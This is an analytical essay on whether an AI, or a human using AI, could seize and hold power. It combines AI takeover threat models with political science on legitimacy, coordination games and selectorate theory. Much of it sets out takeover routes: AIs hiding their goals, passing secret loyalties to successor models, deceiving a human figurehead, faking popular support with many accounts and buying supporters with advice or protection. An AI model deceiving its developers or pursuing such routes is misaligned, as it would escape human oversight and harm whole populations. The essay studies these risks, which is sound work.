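Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. They have in mind AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would be better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could run robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

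Today, anyone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to join in. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Officials can refuse an illegal order or expose it, and workers can strike. Replacing these people with obedient machines would remove these checks. A coup leader wouldn't have to replace the whole army first, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Once in power, the leader could replace allies too.

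Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a few people could get AI on their side. The simplest is to make it openly loyal to one person. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. If designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Designers could train them to refuse such orders, but people may be reluctant to let a weapon judge whether its commander is acting lawfully.

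The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until the army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, however, Forethought thought that this kind of deception was easy to discover and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. More advanced AI would make secret loyalties easier to insert, though it should also improve the tools for finding them.

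A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. It might use the AI to outmanoeuvre political opponents, take control of other people's military systems, or build its own forces without human workers who might report the group. The group would need a large lead in AI capability, because people with similarly capable AI could keep one another in check.

An automated army has a weakness that a human one lacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack could disable a country's forces or give an enemy control of them. A ruler would also depend on whoever supplied and ran his machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign orders while the machines they rely on limit which policies they can choose. Replacing soldiers may therefore only shift a ruler's dependence to engineers and suppliers, unless AI can replace those people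 too.

Governments could try to preserve the soldiers' power to refuse. Forethought suggests that junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might be safer if each insisted that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

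### When the AI acts for itself

The ruler in all these scenarios is human. He starts with an office or a company, and people follow his orders while he replaces them. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, says the scenarios "largely translate like-for-like" to an AI that seizes power for itself. The later steps do apply to an AI. Once machines do the fighting, no soldiers are left to disobey, whether the orders come from a president or an AI. An AI could also pass its own hidden goals to its successors, much as the company head passes on a secret loyalty.

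The early steps apply less well to an AI. A president can use his authority as commander-in-chief to demand robots that obey him, and a chief executive can demand private access to the company's best model. An AI that demanded either would alarm its developers, so it would have to gain control secretly or work through a human who already had authority.

Such a human might come forward on his own. Forethought considers a coup leader whose AI pretends to share his goals and later seizes power from him. A commenter on the post points out that the leader could do little to prevent this, because he would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily get people to check it when most of them opposed his plans. If the AI handed him power, that would be some evidence of its loyalty. But it might also keep him for a while as a figurehead who believed he was in charge, because he was useful in dealing with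 other countries.

### Winning without governing anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that would not need to govern. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because the AI would develop better technology. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, argues that running on a computer wouldn't confine such an AI. The AI could use robots, and it could pay, trick or ask people to help, though it might need only a couple of them. In Weber's terms, it would have power without domination, since almost nobody would have to obey it. Its unpopularity would hardly matter unless people stopped it in time.

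This argument relies on a huge technological lead. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what else would have to be true for an AI's power to leave people without any. He distinguishes power over others, which means getting them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. If an AI gains illegitimate power over people, they lose by definition. But a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power to do things, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. This concerns power to do things, so it doesn't by itself show that people will lose out.

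Bales describes three ways they might. He uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, whereas Weber's domination can be legitimate. "Incapacitation" means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and "disenfranchisement" means humanity has no influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI has a reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their work or fears what they might do. Bales calls this the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. A much stronger AI would have little reason to give people orders but, depending on its goals, might still take the resources they live on. An AI that only has to say within the next minute whether to buy a particular share has little use for the world's farmland, while one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might want all of it. People could also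 be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, if they kept a flourishing Earth while AIs took the rest of the galaxy.

Even an AI inside the Goldilocks zone might prefer trade to force, because attacking people could be a serious risk. They would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with other AI systems. Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered, including that some AIs will have very broad goals, that people will fail to control those goals, that they will voluntarily hand AIs a lot of power, and that force will work better than cooperation. Disempowerment does not require all ten to be true. If Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, Bales finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

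### While the AI still needs people

Before an AI could do without people, it would have to get through a period when it still needed them and they could refuse to work for it. A post from AI Impacts, Grace's research group, argues that killing everyone then would be suicide for the AI, because people run and repair the power grid and make the chips that AI runs on. Those chips last about five to seven years, and engineers learn the skills to make new ones from each other on the job. An AI could try to master all this first, but people would be more likely to notice it making chips than lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade or force people with these skills to help, but they are spread across the world. One reader replied that the post exaggerates the difficulties because it doesn't seriously consider how an AI would try to solve them.

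An AI that needs people alive doesn't necessarily need their consent. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep growing if every human suddenly died. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control before they were self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work.

How much those workers could demand would depend partly on how many of them the AI needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly. Lee, the journalist who thinks AI agents are easy to control, doubts that thousands would be enough. Machines might do 99 percent of the work at a mine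 in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the rest. He can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, but he doesn't think they would put up with it.

The miner in Chile could refuse only if he knew he was working for the AI, and his refusal would achieve little unless others joined him. Philip's bankers acted together, but millions of workers in rival countries, each employed by an ordinary company, would find that much harder. An AI that openly attacked people would give them a reason to unite, so it would do better to keep paying wages and stay hidden.

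A human ruler would have an easier time. His soldiers and officials already obey him, and he can present each step of automation as a way to save money or defend the country.

The period of dependence may also be short. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in a field of work. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without the people. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. By then AI would learn physical skills quickly, so replacing people in mines and chip factories would mainly require building enough robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*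 also predicts a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots replace them.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He once wrote that pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they still weren't, although the company he had visited was far bigger. He thinks robot hands are much worse than human ones and that robots break down too often. Cotra suspects that poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, in which case progress in AI would help directly. Neither knows how many people AI production needs today, and Cotra would like someone to map it in detail. People will have decades in which they could refuse to cooperate if Lee is right, but they may have only a few years if Cotra is, in which case they would have to recognise the danger early.

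### Where the three views part

Writers disagree about whether holding power requires legitimacy. Grace's argument gives some reason to think it does, whereas Kulveit and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, describe AIs that could do without it. Even if machines did nearly all the work of soldiers and officials, the question would remain open, because the people still doing some of that work might be able to stop the rest.

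An AI that needed some people might pay them, and political scientists have a formal model of how many supporters a ruler must keep satisfied. But supporters also have to believe that the payments will continue, and soldiers who can see machines being built to replace them have good reason to doubt that.

The three views also differ on whether an AI could win trust or acceptance openly. Grace doubts it could, while Harari thinks good advice may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think trust would be useful to an AI, but that trickery could replace it.

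An AI that people would not accept would have to go unnoticed until they could no longer stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch such an AI early. Forethought fears that even careful tests could miss a hidden loyalty, especially if the company that built the AI is far ahead of its inspectors. An AI might stay hidden longer by acting through people, but any of them could expose it.

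## Whether seizing and keeping power requires legitimacy

Political scientists disagree about whether human rulers need legitimacy to take or keep power. If rulers don't need it, an AI that nobody thought had a right to command would be at less of a disadvantage than Grace's argument suggests.

### Why rulers might need it

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that a few people can govern the many, who are always stronger, because of opinion. An Egyptian sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to win over the soldiers he used to do it. The opinion Hume had in mind includes both the belief that a government is useful and the belief that it has a right to rule, but only the second is legitimacy. Hume also saw that a tyrant can't frighten a whole country with his own strength, and that people fear him because they presume others will obey him.

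The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a method of resistance on a similar idea. He argued that a ruler's money, information and means of punishment all come from people who cooperate with him, so they can bring him down by refusing to cooperate. Tax collectors can stop collecting, and police officers can stay at home. But people cooperate for many reasons, and Sharp's own list includes habit, fear, self-interest and a sense of duty. Sharp makes a good case that a ruler needs cooperation, but this doesn't show that the ruler needs legitimacy. A ruler would also need less cooperation from people if machines could collect the taxes.

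Weber thought that a ruler's staff would be unreliable if they didn't believe in his right to command. Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power*, sets three conditions for legitimacy that go beyond belief: the ruler gained and uses power within the rules, people can justify those rules, and there is evidence that the ruled consent. A general who seizes the presidency fails the first condition. A king who inherits his throne lawfully fails the second if his subjects no longer think that birth entitles anyone to rule.

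Beetham thinks legitimacy helps explain why governments collapse. He argues that it is more than a belief rulers instil in people. If it were only that, we would have to blame the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 on poor public relations rather than on how they ruled. On this view, an AI that was very good at persuasion would still be vulnerable if no accepted rule had put it in charge.

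### Several causes under one name

Xavier Marquez (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* that social scientists should stop using legitimacy to explain obedience. He thinks these explanations conceal very different mechanisms, some of them inconsistent with one another, and that we would learn more by studying each mechanism in its own setting.

Suppose soldiers keep guarding a palace through a week of riots. One thinks the president won a fair election, another wants his pension, and a third expects the rest of the unit to stay and doesn't want to be the only deserter. If we say the soldiers obey because the president is legitimate, we can't predict what will happen when the pension fund runs out of money. The second soldier will probably leave. The third may follow if he sees enough others go, while the first might stay without pay.

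Marquez also describes the Mexica, or Aztecs, who greeted a new ruler with anxious speeches urging him to behave well. *Aztec Legitimacy* (Farley, 2013) reproduces a passage from Marquez in which the Mexica recall that once they had selected a man, he was already "our lord, our executioner and our enemy". They had chosen him and recognised him as their ruler, but they dreaded him. Whether he was legitimate depends on whether the word refers to how he got the post or how people felt about him afterwards.

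This is a strong objection to using legitimacy as a catch-all, but it doesn't show that belief in a right to rule has no effect. The first soldier's belief is still one of the mechanisms, and the main alternative to it is the third soldier's reason for staying.

### Obeying because others obey

The third soldier, like the men in the Army of Flanders, obeys as long as he expects the others to obey. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person does best by doing what the others do. A president can therefore stay in office even if every soldier hates him.

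*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models regime change as a game in which each citizen gets an imperfect impression of the government's strength and attacks if it looks weak enough. The government gives up if the attack is larger than its strength. Suppose that taking part in a victory is worth 1 to a citizen, and that she loses 0.3 by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. She attacks if she thinks the government is more than 30 percent likely to give up, regardless of whether it has a right to rule.

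In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used a related model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a new place of exile for him, because he could stay in France only until April.

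Kuran argues that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the friends and favours they would gain or lose by speaking up, which depend on which side is stronger, against the discomfort of lying about their views. Kuran leaves the political outcome out of this decision because one person has so little effect on who governs. What people say in public can therefore change suddenly even if their private opinions hardly change.

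In an example from Kuran, each of ten people will join a protest only once a certain share of the group is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests whatever the others do, but one person is only 10 percent of the group, so nobody else joins. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because a policeman insulted her that morning, she joins too. That brings the protest to 20 percent, which is enough for the third person, and each new protester then brings in the next until everyone but the tenth person is protesting.

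General discontent is a poor predictor of what such a group will do. If everyone from the third person onwards became much angrier and their thresholds fell to 20, the original protest would still stop at one person, because nobody would go second. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) confirms mathematically that small changes in thresholds can greatly change the outcome, and that a movement fails at the start if too few people have low thresholds.

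Real crowds don't always tip so suddenly. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which draws on the Tunisian uprising, finds that one person's revolt can set off a rebellion without planning if active people keep forming lasting new ties. If their network is fixed or the new ties soon break, the number of rebels rises gradually. A ruler who controls how people meet and talk may therefore get more warning. High expectations can also hurt the opposition. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out that a movement can quickly collapse when people expect a huge protest and turnout falls slightly short. Some people who expect a huge crowd may also stay home because they think it will manage without them, and none of these thresholds accounts for that.

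Private belief still matters in Kuran's account, because it helps to set people's thresholds for joining a revolt. As the Shah's position weakened, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini, but some held out at great risk even after the Shah had fallen. The model implies that those who privately preferred him most would hold out longest, because they would find it hardest to pretend otherwise. If many people think a ruler has a right to command, their thresholds will be high, and it will take a larger shock to start a revolt.

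### How plotters win a coup

In a coup, soldiers or officials try to take over the government from within. For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. About half of all coups fail. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win.

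Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game among soldiers. They can't easily tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is "supremely dangerous", as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* puts it. According to *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Singh's book and two others, plotters usually go on the radio and announce that they have already won. A soldier who doesn't believe the announcement may still fall in line because he thinks others will believe it. The essay contrasts Singh's view with two older ones. If coups were like elections, the side that more soldiers preferred would win, and plotters would use the radio to explain why they deserved support. If coups were like battles, plotters would seize the radio station to direct their own forces and cut off the other side's.

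Much of Singh's research took place in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. In 1978 nearly all of its senior commanders wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they couldn't all meet without him because it would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the command structure, and the general used it as an excuse to call a series of meetings. The meetings let each commander see that the others also wanted Acheampong gone, and ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

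Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking member of the Ghanaian forces, took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about him and begged people not to cooperate, which made it look frightened. Many soldiers heard rumours, did not know how many people supported him, and stood aside.

Singh's correlation doesn't prove that looking like a winner causes plotters to win, since plotters with more troops or a weaker opponent will also find it easier to look like winners. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, raises a similar problem about revolutions. In his model, militants use violence to convince the public that many others oppose the government, but they become active only where people are already prepared to rise up. Violence and mass protest would then occur together even if the violence contributed nothing. Rawlings is better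 evidence, because he had so few men that it is hard to explain his success by his strength.

### Staying in power

A coup may be over in a day or two, while people know little about what is happening. A ruler who wants to stay in power has to get through years in which people learn what he is like and he sometimes looks weak.

Johannes Gerschewski argues in *The three pillars of stability* (2013) that autocracies (undemocratic governments) last because of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Co-optation means giving possible rivals a stake in the government, such as a ministry or a seat in parliament. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski says that rulers legitimise their rule to control ordinary citizens, repress the opposition so that it can't organise, and co-opt members of the elite who might otherwise turn on them.

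His examples of legitimation mostly concern results. East Germany's government had promised a utopia, but from the 1970s it came under pressure to deliver a better life, and citizens grew disillusioned when it didn't. Mexicans voted for the ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) for decades because they associated it with economic growth. In 2000 a younger generation that had not lived through the stable years voted it out. China's Communist Party recovered support after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 through economic growth, nationalism and ideology.

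These cases only weakly support the claim that rulers need people to believe in their right to rule. A Mexican could have voted for the PRI because it made him better off, without having any view about its right to govern. Gerschewski's definition of legitimation is also loose in the way Marquez complains about, since it covers attempts to win anything from active consent to "mere toleration". Gerschewski admits, too, that there is only anecdotal evidence that legitimation matters.

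Statistical tests haven't settled whether autocrats need legitimacy to stay in power. *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* (Schneider and Maerz, 2017) reports that in an earlier test, those three supports explained little about which competitive autocracies survived, meaning undemocratic governments that allow real but unfair elections. Schneider and Maerz looked at combinations of the three, using elections held between 1990 and 2009, and found that none mattered in isolation. Legitimacy is especially hard to measure because people who live under surveillance censor their answers to surveys, as The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* notes. A survey in 1977, for example, might have found the Shah of Iran very popular, though he was overthrown in 1979.

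Gerschewski reports better evidence that one-party governments are more stable than other autocracies. A ruling party can settle quarrels among powerful people before they turn into coups, and national leaders can use its elections to learn which local officials are loyal and competent. Neither advantage depends on whether ordinary citizens believe the party has a right to rule.

Even so, rulers who took power by force often behave as if they need more than force to keep it. Rawlings went on to win presidential elections in 1992 and 1996. He may have wanted foreign aid or a less dangerous way to deal with his rivals, but elections also gave people a reason to obey him that didn't depend on what they expected the soldiers to do next. Kuran notes that revolutionary governments tend to repress and indoctrinate even people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests they do this because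 their leaders remember how quickly the last government lost its support.

### What an AI would need people to expect

If seizing and keeping power depends mostly on expectations, any ruler, human or AI, needs people to believe that others will comply. Each person must also think that the others believe this, as the Ghanaian commanders did only after their meetings.

An AI could have power because people expect each other to obey it, even if no one thinks it has a right to command. At a port where an AI decides when each ship docks, a crane driver would follow its schedule because the ships, lorries and customs officers do. If he made up his own, he would wait at an empty quay. He might think it absurd that a machine gives him orders, but he would keep following them until he heard that the others were about to stop.

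An AI would find it harder to get started. Ghanaians could easily imagine that Rawlings would succeed because they had seen soldiers take over before, but nobody has seen a country obey an AI. If an AI announced on the radio that it was now in charge, most listeners would expect everyone else to ignore it, or would think it was a hoax. It would do better to begin with tasks where people already follow its instructions, or to issue orders in the name of an official whom people already expect each other to obey.

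A human ruler who used AI would have that advantage from the start. He could also use AI to make his support look larger, for example by running thousands of accounts that praised him. People who knew such accounts were easy to fake might discount them, but they would still be unsure whether others did.

Obedient machines would help a ruler of either kind, even if they replaced only a few people. In the version of Kuran's example in which nine people protest, replacing the second person with a machine that never protests would stop the protest at one person again, because nobody else will join at 10 percent. But a ruler would have trouble knowing whom to replace, because people hide their thresholds from the government and may not know them themselves. An AI that read everyone's messages might guess better than the Shah's police did.

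### When expectations would not be enough

Power that rests only on expectations can be lost as quickly as it was gained. If the port's AI failed for a day and the crane drivers managed without it, each would learn that the others had managed too. A ruler people believed in might survive such a failure. If rulers with a recognised right to command kept their followers after a public display of weakness, while otherwise similar rulers lost theirs, that would be one sign that expectations aren't enough.

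It is unclear whether a lack of legitimacy defeated the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. The plotters included almost all the senior members of the government, and they had Boris Yeltsin surrounded in the Russian parliament with overwhelming force. Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president two months earlier, made speeches asserting his moral legitimacy, and the coup fell apart. But his allies were also spreading rumours that it was already failing, and the plotters quarrelled and put off their assault. *Power Lies Trembling*, following Singh, treats the episode as a failure to control information. Soldiers may have held back because they thought Yeltsin was the rightful president, or because his being free to speak suggested that the plotters were losing. They may also have expected others to side with him because he was elected, in which case legitimacy mattered because it helped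 people predict which side others would choose.

People who fight on when they are likely to lose are a clearer problem for the coordination view. In Paris in June 1848, workers rose against an elected assembly that had closed the public workshops for the unemployed. The assembly was united, the army kept its discipline, and volunteers came by train from the provinces to fight the rebels. If everyone had only wanted to be on the winning side, the rising should have ended almost at once. Instead, as History News Network recounts, the city split into two camps, and five days of fighting left ten thousand people dead or wounded. Conviction kept the rebels fighting, though here it worked against the government.

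The most direct test for an AI would be an experiment in which people receive the same order from either an AI or a human official, and all learn that nearly everyone else has complied. If people refused the AI much more often, the expectation that others will obey would not be enough to give it a human official's power. The experiment would also have to penalize refusal, because people may defy an AI in a laboratory but obey it when their jobs depend on it.

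## Whether an AI could pay the supporters a ruler needs

An AI that nobody accepted as legitimate might still keep supporters by paying them, as the promise of a pension kept one soldier at the palace during the riots. Political scientists have a theory of how many supporters a human ruler must pay, and how much, which gives a rough idea of what paying supporters would cost an AI.

### What supporters cost a human ruler

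In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues asked why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption, war and misery stay. They argued that a leader's survival in office depends on how many people the leader has to satisfy, an account known as selectorate theory. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some formal say in who leads, and the winning coalition (W) is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy, S is all the voters and W is enough of them to win an election. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few dozen generals and officials. A talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* extends the theory to companies, where shareholders have a vote.

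A leader has a budget to spend on private goods, such as a monopoly on cement imports, which only the coalition receives, and public goods, such as roads, which everyone receives. Bribing five million voters costs far more than bribing ten generals, so leaders who need many supporters build roads instead. Leaders keep whatever they don't have to spend.

Supporters stay with a ruler unless a rival offers them more. But the rival may drop them once he is in power, and this risk grows when many other people could take their places. The tsars gave senior posts mostly to nobles, so a minister who changed sides had a fair chance of another post. Stalin could appoint almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family, so his officials had much more to lose if he fell. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, the pool of people who could join it, is therefore loyal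 and needs smaller rewards.

Zeilberger (2024) sets out the full model in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. A simpler version leaves out public goods and assumes that the value supporters place on money is proportional to the amount. Suppose the ruler pays each supporter x a year, and each year of delay multiplies a payment's value to the supporter by d, where d is less than 1. The payments are then worth x + dx + d²x + … = x/(1 − d) in total.

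A rival who gives away the whole budget can offer each of the W people he needs R/W in his first year. After that he chooses his own favourites, so anyone who helped him has only a W/S chance of being among them and getting x a year. His offer is worth R/W + (W/S)dx/(1 − d). The ruler keeps his supporters if his own payments are worth at least as much, which means paying each of them at least

x = (1 − d)(R/W) / (1 − dW/S).

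Let R be 100 and d be 0.9. A ruler who needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000 has to pay each of them 1.01 a year, or about 10 in total, and keeps about 90. If he needs 500 of the 1,000, each gets less than 0.04, but the total rises to about 18 because a supporter who changes sides has an even chance of a place under the rival.

### How well the theory fits real governments

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors compared many countries and found that those with larger coalitions had healthier, more literate people and faster growth. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, and something else about democracy might explain the benefits. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the method meant to separate the two attributed everything they had in common to coalition size, in effect leaving democracy out. After Clarke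 and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost their statistical significance or reversed direction. The original estimate that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest was more than four times too large.

*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepted the correction and reported new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more than other aspects of democracy did for 25 of them. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical because the measures of coalition size were so crude. The original measure sorted every government into one of five sizes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built another from the data of V-Dem,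 a project that measures democracy around the world.

*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment that set the size of the coalition each leader needed. Leaders who needed few supporters were more likely to reward particular people, while those who needed many relied heavily on public goods. This is good evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts, although a leader who loses a vote in a laboratory loses much less than a dictator who loses power.

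Gallagher and Hanson also object that the theory treats supporters as interchangeable people who all want the same things. It implies that Communist states should all look like North Korea, yet narrow elites also rule China and Vietnam, which grew fast and greatly reduced poverty. Gallagher and Hanson think who the supporters are matters at least as much as how many there are, since a small coalition may itself want economic growth. A V-Dem brief reviews related research, which holds that both the number and the diversity of a government's supporters affect how long it lasts.

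The original theory also left out possible revolts by people outside the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added them in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In their model, leaders respond to a threat of revolution either by suppressing freedoms that would help people organise or by providing more public goods, depending partly on where the government gets its money. Gallagher and Hanson reply that this version still lumps schools and free speech together as public goods, so it can't describe a government that provides one and forbids the other.

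Most of this dispute is about schools, health and growth, which tells us little about what it takes to keep a general loyal. Gallagher and Hanson raise a further objection in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that matters more for an AI. They doubt that the selectorate and winning coalition mean much where formal rules for changing rulers are missing or make no difference. An AI that seized power would be an extreme case, since no rule would determine who could choose or replace it. The nearest thing to a selectorate might be everyone able to do the jobs it needed people for. With the selectorate defined that way, the formula still shows whether costs would rise or fall, but we shouldn't treat its exact figures as predictions.

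### A ruler whose promises people doubt

Suppose an AI needs 10 supporters out of 1,000, and they think there is only a 50% chance that it will keep paying them after this year. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Supporters count this year's payment in full and later ones at half, so x a year is worth 5.5x to each of them, instead of the 10x it would be worth if they were certain the payments would continue.

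The AI's rival is a human whom the supporters trust completely. He offers each supporter 10 in his first year and a 1 percent chance of 1.01 a year after that, which adds only 0.09. To match the total of 10.09, the AI has to pay each supporter about 1.83 a year. This raises its total bill from about 10 to about 18, roughly what a trusted ruler would pay to keep 500 supporters.

In this model, an AI with a budget of 100 could easily afford this. If its supporters saw only a one in ten chance that it would pay them after this year, the bill would be about 53. The bill would exceed the budget only if they expected nothing after the first payment, and then only slightly. Making people distrust the rival too would hardly help the AI, because almost everything he offers comes in the first year.

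If the AI paid its supporters ten years' wages in advance, they would have no reason to stay once they had the money. The AI would do better to make its promises of future pay more believable, which may depend on whether anyone could punish it for breaking them.

The model also assumes that supporters care only about what they get. A supporter who hated taking orders from an AI would want more than 1.83, while one who thought the AI had a right to give orders would accept less. Legitimacy would then be worth a definite amount of money to an AI, though a rich enough AI could manage without it.

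### What an AI could pay with

An AI could offer some things that few human rulers can. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), opens with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in return for a hundred-year lease on Ohio. It threatens to take its knowledge to China if the government refuses. Later it supplies a plan for paying off the national debt and warns that the government must follow it exactly. The government doesn't, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks the yogurt could stand for the people who will control AI rather than for AI itself, but either could make such a bargain.

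An AI can give advice without a bank account, and no one can steal its expertise as they could steal its cash. In selectorate theory, private rewards become expensive as the coalition grows, but an AI could probably advise 500 people for little more than it would cost to advise ten. It could still refuse to advise everyone else, which makes its advice something like what economists call a club good, a good shared only among members. An AI might therefore be able to reward a far larger coalition than a dictator could afford to bribe.

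Some advice, such as a tip about which shares to buy, loses its value when many people have it. Other advice is useful only once. If an AI gave a minister the cure for his daughter's illness, he would be grateful, but he would no longer need the AI. It would have a stronger hold on him if it ran his ministry's computer systems, which he needs every day.

Carvalho describes how such a hold could work between companies. Once a firm depends on AI, its supplier can raise the price and take most of the profit. The supplier could also punish the firm by denying it access, or by making the firm's AI agents slightly worse, which might be hard to prove. Carvalho's suppliers are companies run by people, but an AI that decided whom to serve could do the same. Carvalho notes, though, that if advanced AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run on their own computers, the leading companies could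 no longer coerce anyone by refusing service.

Rulers also reward supporters by protecting them from competitors. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (José Kaire, 2026) describes how Mexican presidents opened up the economy, which threatened the influence of their own party's elite. To compensate the elite, the presidents cracked down on opposition groups they had long tolerated. An AI that could spot a new political party while it still had twenty members could offer supporters a lot of this protection. Human governments already use technology this way. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce unrest.

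Information is harder to trade. An AI that read a ministry's email could tell a general which of his colleagues was plotting against him, and he might value that more than money. But he couldn't easily check it, and he wouldn't know what the AI was telling his colleagues about him.

### Who would hold the money

Many supporters would still want cash, which a person or a company would have to hold for the AI. Whoever held it would be dangerous to the AI, because a rival in selectorate theory is someone who can offer the whole budget to the people the ruler depends on. A treasurer with sole control of the account could immediately make that offer or keep the money.

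The AI could divide the money among several people or require three signatures for each payment. That would make theft harder, but more people would know whose money it was, and any of them could tell the police.

An AI working inside a finance ministry could reward people without owning anything, for example by steering public contracts to their firms. But those people would have little reason to be loyal to the AI. They might not know it had chosen them, and the state would be paying them, so they would lose nothing if the minister turned the AI off and left the contracts in place.

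Carvalho suggests that AI companies could gain influence over public money. If machines replaced many workers, governments would collect much less income tax just as more people needed welfare. They would have to tax AI companies instead, and those companies could demand a say in what the government spent. This power would belong to the companies' owners, unless an AI was making their decisions.

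Carvalho also quotes a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that an AI could take $100,000, design a product, have it manufactured and sell it, mostly on its own. The main human left would be the owner of the $100,000. Even after replacing its workers and managers, the AI might still have to keep the owner content, because the money would legally be the owner's.

### When machines replace the supporters

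For most people, one benefit of being needed by rulers has been the right to vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose, argues that elites shared power partly because they needed large armies, taxes to pay for wars and educated workers. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers had to offer soldiers something for risking their lives, and a vote was more convincing than a promise of future benefits because voters could defend those benefits later.

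Von Knebel expects drones and software to reduce all of these needs except perhaps the need for taxes. A ruler might still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do with oil income, which Kulveit and colleagues compared to AI profits. Von Knebel also mentions reasons for doubt. Countries still compete for skilled engineers, and if armed drones became widely available, governments might have new reasons to fear their citizens.

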